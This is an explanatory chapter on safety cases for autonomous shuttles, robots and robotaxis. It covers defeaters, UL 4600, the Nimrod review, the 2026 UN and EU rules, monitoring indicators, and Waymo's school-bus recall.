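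This would work for injuries but not for deaths, which are much rarer. For deaths, a maker could adopt an absolute limit. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats a risk of death of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In a million homes with three people each, that would still allow three deaths a year. The maker would need about 3 million person-years without a death, or a year in all of those homes, to show from death counts alone, with 95% confidence, that the robot meets this limit. Before the robot goes on sale, the maker has to argue from its design that the risk is acceptable, including from constraints such as the one on its gripper.

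## The safety case before and after release

A safety case is the maker's argument that its tea-carrying robot is safe enough to sell. By this stage the maker has a list of rated hazards, some protective measures and some test results, and the safety case explains why these justify the sale. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8*, a British rule for military aircraft, describes the parts of a safety case as one or more claims, a structured and explicit argument, and a body of evidence.

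The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence is a record of 30,000 test sequences without a missed pedestrian, the argument must explain why 30,000 are enough and why they resemble the streets where the machine will work. This may require information from more than one organisation. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, proposes two safety cases for low-speed automated vehicles, one from the manufacturer and one from the operator. The manufacturer knows how well the vehicle detects people, while the operator knows the route and who cleans the camera lenses.

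### An argument for a driverless shuttle

The hypothetical shuttle from "Setting safety requirements for a trained model" drives at 10 m/s and must hit no more than one pedestrian in 10 million hours. The top claim in its safety case might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on one route, in daylight, for a year. The team supports this claim with smaller ones and writes down a doubt that would defeat each of them.

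| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The hazard list covers the serious ways the shuttle can hurt someone | An STPA, accident reports, and a review by local bus drivers and fire crews | Nobody considered a person lying in the road |
| B. People step in front of the shuttle at most once in 2,000 hours | Camera counts along the route | The counts come from the school holidays |
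| C. The detector completely misses at most one of these people in 10,000 | 30,000 recorded sequences without a complete miss | All the recordings come from summer |
| D. The planner and brakes fail in at most one encounter in 10,000 | Track tests and a search for shared causes | Wet leaves double the braking distance |
| E. A stopped shuttle does not hold up emergency services for long | A procedure for fire crews to move it | No fire crew has tried the procedure |

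Claims B, C and D together give the collision limit, by the same arithmetic as in that earlier section.

The doubt about summer recordings means that the evidence no longer supports claim C, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Suppose a quarter of the encounters take place in winter, when people wear dark coats and the detector completely misses one person in 1,000. Those misses alone would occur in one in 4,000 encounters over the year, two and a half times the limit. The team can record winter sequences, drive more slowly in winter, or narrow the top claim to the summer months. If it does none of these, the doubt stays in the safety case as an open problem that a reviewer can see.

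Claim A is usually the hardest to support, because the other claims cover only hazards that somebody has listed. AMLAS doesn't check Claim A, because AMLAS covers only a single learned component. Further guidance from the University of York covers whole autonomous systems and includes an argument pattern for operation outside the intended conditions. For the shuttle, that pattern would cover what happens when fog arrives halfway along the route.

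### UL 4600

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, sets out what a safety case must cover. It does not set a maximum accident rate or a required number of test miles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the standard's scope as the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it, including the developers' tools and safety culture.

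Under UL 4600, a developer has to assess whether the total risk of the complete system, called the item, is acceptable. Rating each hazardous event separately can miss this total, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The developer also has to address any risks that arise only from several hazards together.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which list topics, hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider. Developers must address some prompts in every safety case, may omit others if they give a reason, and can treat the rest as advice. A prompt about unusual postures might have led the shuttle's team to consider a person lying in the road. Prompts can also pass on what one company has learned, so that after a robotaxi drags a pedestrian, every other developer has to consider what its own cars would do with someone underneath. But a team can answer a prompt with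 one careless sentence, and a list of known problems is less useful for finding new ones.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the safety case. The assessor may work for the developer but must be free to report that the argument fails.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method appeared earlier, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

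The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. It missed the key dangers, and with them the best chance of preventing the accident. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

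Bias toward approval makes a review weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a friendly reviewer approves 95% of safe designs and 80% of unsafe ones, approval raises the chance that the design is safe from 50% to only 54%. If a reviewer who looks for faults approves 90% of safe designs and 30% of unsafe ones, approval raises that chance to 75%.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include a search for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record defeaters, which are doubts about the safety argument, and show how they resolved each one. Developers who have to find a doubt about every claim are doing much of what Leveson recommends. An independent assessor can add doubts that the developers missed or preferred to leave out.

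This reply is only partly convincing, because the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the review found had not done its job properly. A team can also list harmless doubts and answer them all. The assessor needs enough time, expertise and access to test data to find serious doubts, and the authority to delay a release.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases", and having people who knew the aircraft write them. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after his review, and the authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still describes the approach as good practice, on the grounds that an operator who understands the system should find and manage its risks, not just follow someone else's rules. Leveson's criticism is a strong reason to change how people write and review safety cases but a weaker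 reason to drop them, because a company that only has to pass a fixed set of tests may also stop looking for hazards once it has passed.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules rely heavily on safety cases. At a session in March, a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle regulations.

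GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) summarise what manufacturers must do:

- They must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. An auditor would look, for example, at who can stop a release and what happens to a test driver's report of a near miss.
- They must write a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely and poses no unreasonable risk.
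- They must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible.
- They must monitor the vehicles in service and report on their safety.
- They must fit a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

A recording can be too short to cover a whole incident. A drafting proposal of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs and later revised, specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In the Cruise case, a recording with those limits, timed from the robotaxi's impact with the woman, would have shown the Nissan hitting her and most of the dragging. It would have missed her stepping into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi's impact and the last 1.8 seconds before the robotaxi came to rest.

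The rules also require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark. They can model a reference driver or define good behaviour, with no presumption that either approach is better.

The choice of reference driver can change whether a collision counts as avoidable. Suppose one manufacturer's reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another's in 1.5 seconds, and both then brake at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, they stop in 17.5 and 25 metres. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, only the first driver could stop in time, so an authority has to examine the reference driver as closely as the car.

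Without a fixed pass mark, manufacturers can't simply train their cars to do well in a published set of scenarios, but more depends on the skill of the people who judge the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain reported in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements had no matching assessment, and vice versa. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but described them as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

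#### When the rules take effect

According to a UN News report republished by Global Issues, the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month. That timing fits neither of the two international agreements under which the forum adopted the rules.

UN Regulation No. 185 is the version under the 1958 Agreement, which covers regulations that countries use to approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

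The 1998 Agreement covers global technical regulations, which countries must turn into national rules themselves. The agreement's version of the regulation, No. 26, entered its register on 24 June 2026. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs lists the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and the United States among those that voted for it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is then expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. The regulation therefore has no single starting date for cars on the road.

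In July 2026, NHTSA in the United States opened a one-year comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

### Robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The UN rules cover passenger and goods vehicles, so they don't apply to a robot in a warehouse. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will apply to most such robots from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks, reduce them and keep technical documentation that shows how they did so. It doesn't explicitly require a safety case, but the documentation can contain much of the evidence found in one.

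Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It isn't obvious whether this phrase includes a detector that learns during development and stays fixed after the sale. If a trained planner steers the robot while a laser scanner with fixed logic stops it near people, the planner probably doesn't perform a safety function. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the protection simple and separate from the planner.

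The regulation also covers changes after the sale. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in ways its maker intended. If a warehouse owner installs software that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and this creates a hazard that needs new protective measures, the owner may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Machines must also log each version of safety software installed after the sale and keep the record for five years after installation, which lets investigators find out which version was running when a robot hit someone.

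### Estimating the risk at release and watching it afterwards

At release, a developer has an estimate of the residual risk, and use of the machine can confirm or contradict it. Suppose the evidence at release is worth $M_0$ miles of driving with $k_0$ near misses, and the fleet then drives $M$ miles with $k$ near misses. If both are equally relevant, a simple updated estimate of the rate is:

$$\hat r = \frac{k_0 + k}{M_0 + M}$$

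If the developer expected one near miss per 100,000 miles, based on evidence equivalent to 200,000 miles, $k_0$ is 2. Eight near misses in the first 300,000 miles on the road raise the estimate to 10 in 500,000, or one per 50,000 miles. The risk at release was probably about twice what the developer thought, and any claim that depended on the lower rate needs rechecking.

A safety performance indicator makes this check routine. It is a measure with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For the shuttle, one indicator could track how often people step in front of it. If this happens once every 500 hours instead of once every 2,000, claim B is false and the expected collision rate is four times the limit, even if the shuttle has not hit anyone yet.

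#### An indicator for school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass at most one in 10,000 stopped buses, and that its cars meet 200 stopped buses per school day in one city. Over 20 school days they would meet 4,000, so if the claim is true, the expected number of illegal passes is at most 0.4.

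| Threshold for an alarm in 20 school days | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 33% | 98% |
| Three passes | 0.8% | 76% |

With a threshold of one, the company would get about three false alarms in a 180-day school year. With a threshold of three, it would get one about every 14 years and would probably still notice a tenfold rise within 20 school days. The threshold is only for checking the claim about the rate, so engineers should still investigate every illegal pass, especially if a child was nearby.

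The indicator also needs data from a source that doesn't share the car's mistakes. If the car fails to recognise a stop arm, it may not log an illegal pass, but cameras on the buses would record it.

#### Early warnings

Injuries are a lagging indicator because they show a problem after it has done harm. Leading indicators, such as near misses and short following distances, can reveal it earlier. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, tested some leading indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

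Such scores are useful for comparing two versions of the software but work poorly as alarms for single trips. An indicator with a score near 0.88 might flag 80% of trips with a crash and 20% of trips without one. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, that indicator would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it flagged.

### Model updates and shared software

An update can make evidence in the safety case out of date. If the shuttle's team retrains the detector, the results from the 30,000 sequences don't apply to the new version until the team runs the sequences again. A slower network may also affect claim D, because the shuttle would need more distance to stop. The brake tests remain valid because the brakes haven't changed. If the safety case records which evidence depends on which component, the team can see what to repeat. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to validate and approve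 an AI system again after retraining.

Regulators haven't settled how much of this they should check. The next phase of the UN group's work plan covers system updates and end-to-end driving models, with proposals due by January 2029. Japan has pointed out that investigators may be unable to see why an end-to-end model made a decision, or to reproduce that decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators oversee AI through the manufacturer's management processes, which would avoid a new approval for each model update.

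Under the Dutch proposal, fixes wouldn't have to wait for approval. However, an audit of the process can't show whether this month's model is worse at detecting wheelchair users. A regulator could agree in advance on the tests that each update must pass, and require a new approval only for updates that fail them or change where the vehicle may drive.

A human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger on one route, but a driving program with the same misunderstanding repeats the mistake in every car that runs it. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives 450,000 miles a day, and an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once per 10,000 miles. If all the cars get the update overnight, the error occurs about 45 times on the first day.

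A staged release limits this. If only 30 cars get the update, they drive 4,500 miles a day in total and have about a 95% chance of showing the error within a week. On average, it would occur about three times in that week. A staged release is much less effective against rare errors. An error that occurs once per million miles has only a 3% chance of appearing in that week, but after the full release it would occur about every two days. Shared software also lets a company correct an error in every car at once, if the correction works.

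### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, several Waymo robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The dates in the table come from the NTSB, Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* and Education Week (2026).

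| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo in Atlanta fails to stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of the Atlanta incident. |
| 5 November | Waymo assures the Austin school district that it has made software updates. |
| 17 November | Waymo updates the software again. |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. |
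| 1 December | The district records another illegal pass. |
| 10 December | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars are involved in two more incidents with Austin school buses. |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation. The district has now documented 23 incidents. |

#### How the hazard surfaced

The public evidence came from outside the company. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations there, and a media report led NHTSA to investigate the one in Atlanta. In one Austin case, according to the district's letter as reported by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

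Waymo traced a contributing cause to its software. A car might slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while children could still be crossing. An indicator that measured only whether cars stopped for school buses would have recorded some of these cases as successes. A better indicator would measure whether cars stayed stopped until the bus's stop arm folded in.

#### What the fix did

Waymo told reporters that its 17 November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses. The district objected that five violations had occurred after the 5 November assurance. Those five are weak evidence against the later update, because the district reported them by about 20 November and most could have happened before the 17th. The incidents in December and January are much stronger evidence. Good Morning America's *Waymo issue voluntary software recall after close calls*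 reported in December that all of Waymo's vehicles already had the updated software, so the recall notice did not change the cars further. Education Week confirms that violations continued after the recall.

The update may still have helped. The district had recorded 19 incidents when it asked Waymo to pause, and four more by 23 January. If the school year began in late August, incidents averaged 1.5 a week over about 13 school weeks, then 0.7 a week over about six. At the earlier rate, the chance of four or fewer incidents in those six weeks would be about 6%. The underlying rate therefore probably fell, though Waymo may also have changed how much it drove near schools. The error persisted, and it also occurred in Atlanta, where a local investigation cited by School Bus Fleet found at least six cases.

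To check Waymo's comparison with human drivers, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses its cars met and how often human drivers pass such buses. Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't address the question the district raised. The law requires every driver to stop, so a Waymo car that passes a stopped bus breaks the law even if Waymo's cars do this less often than human drivers (see "How much residual risk is acceptable").

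#### Restricting the cars while the fix was uncertain

The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In safety-case terms, it wanted a narrower operational design domain until the company could support its claim about school buses. School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo did not pause its service.

A full pause would have stopped service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Some passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead, which Waymo's crash record suggests is more dangerous. But Waymo could have considered narrower limits, such as keeping its cars away from bus routes at those times, or making a car that had stopped for a school bus wait until a remote assistant confirmed that the bus's stop arm was in. The wait would have delayed each passenger only briefly, but an assistant can also make mistakes, and the rule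 wouldn't help if the car failed to stop at all.

A company can make this decision easier by writing it into the safety case before release. For example, the case could state that three illegal passes in 20 school days trigger a restriction near school buses until new evidence supports the claim again. The team would then choose the threshold before knowing how much revenue the restriction would cost.
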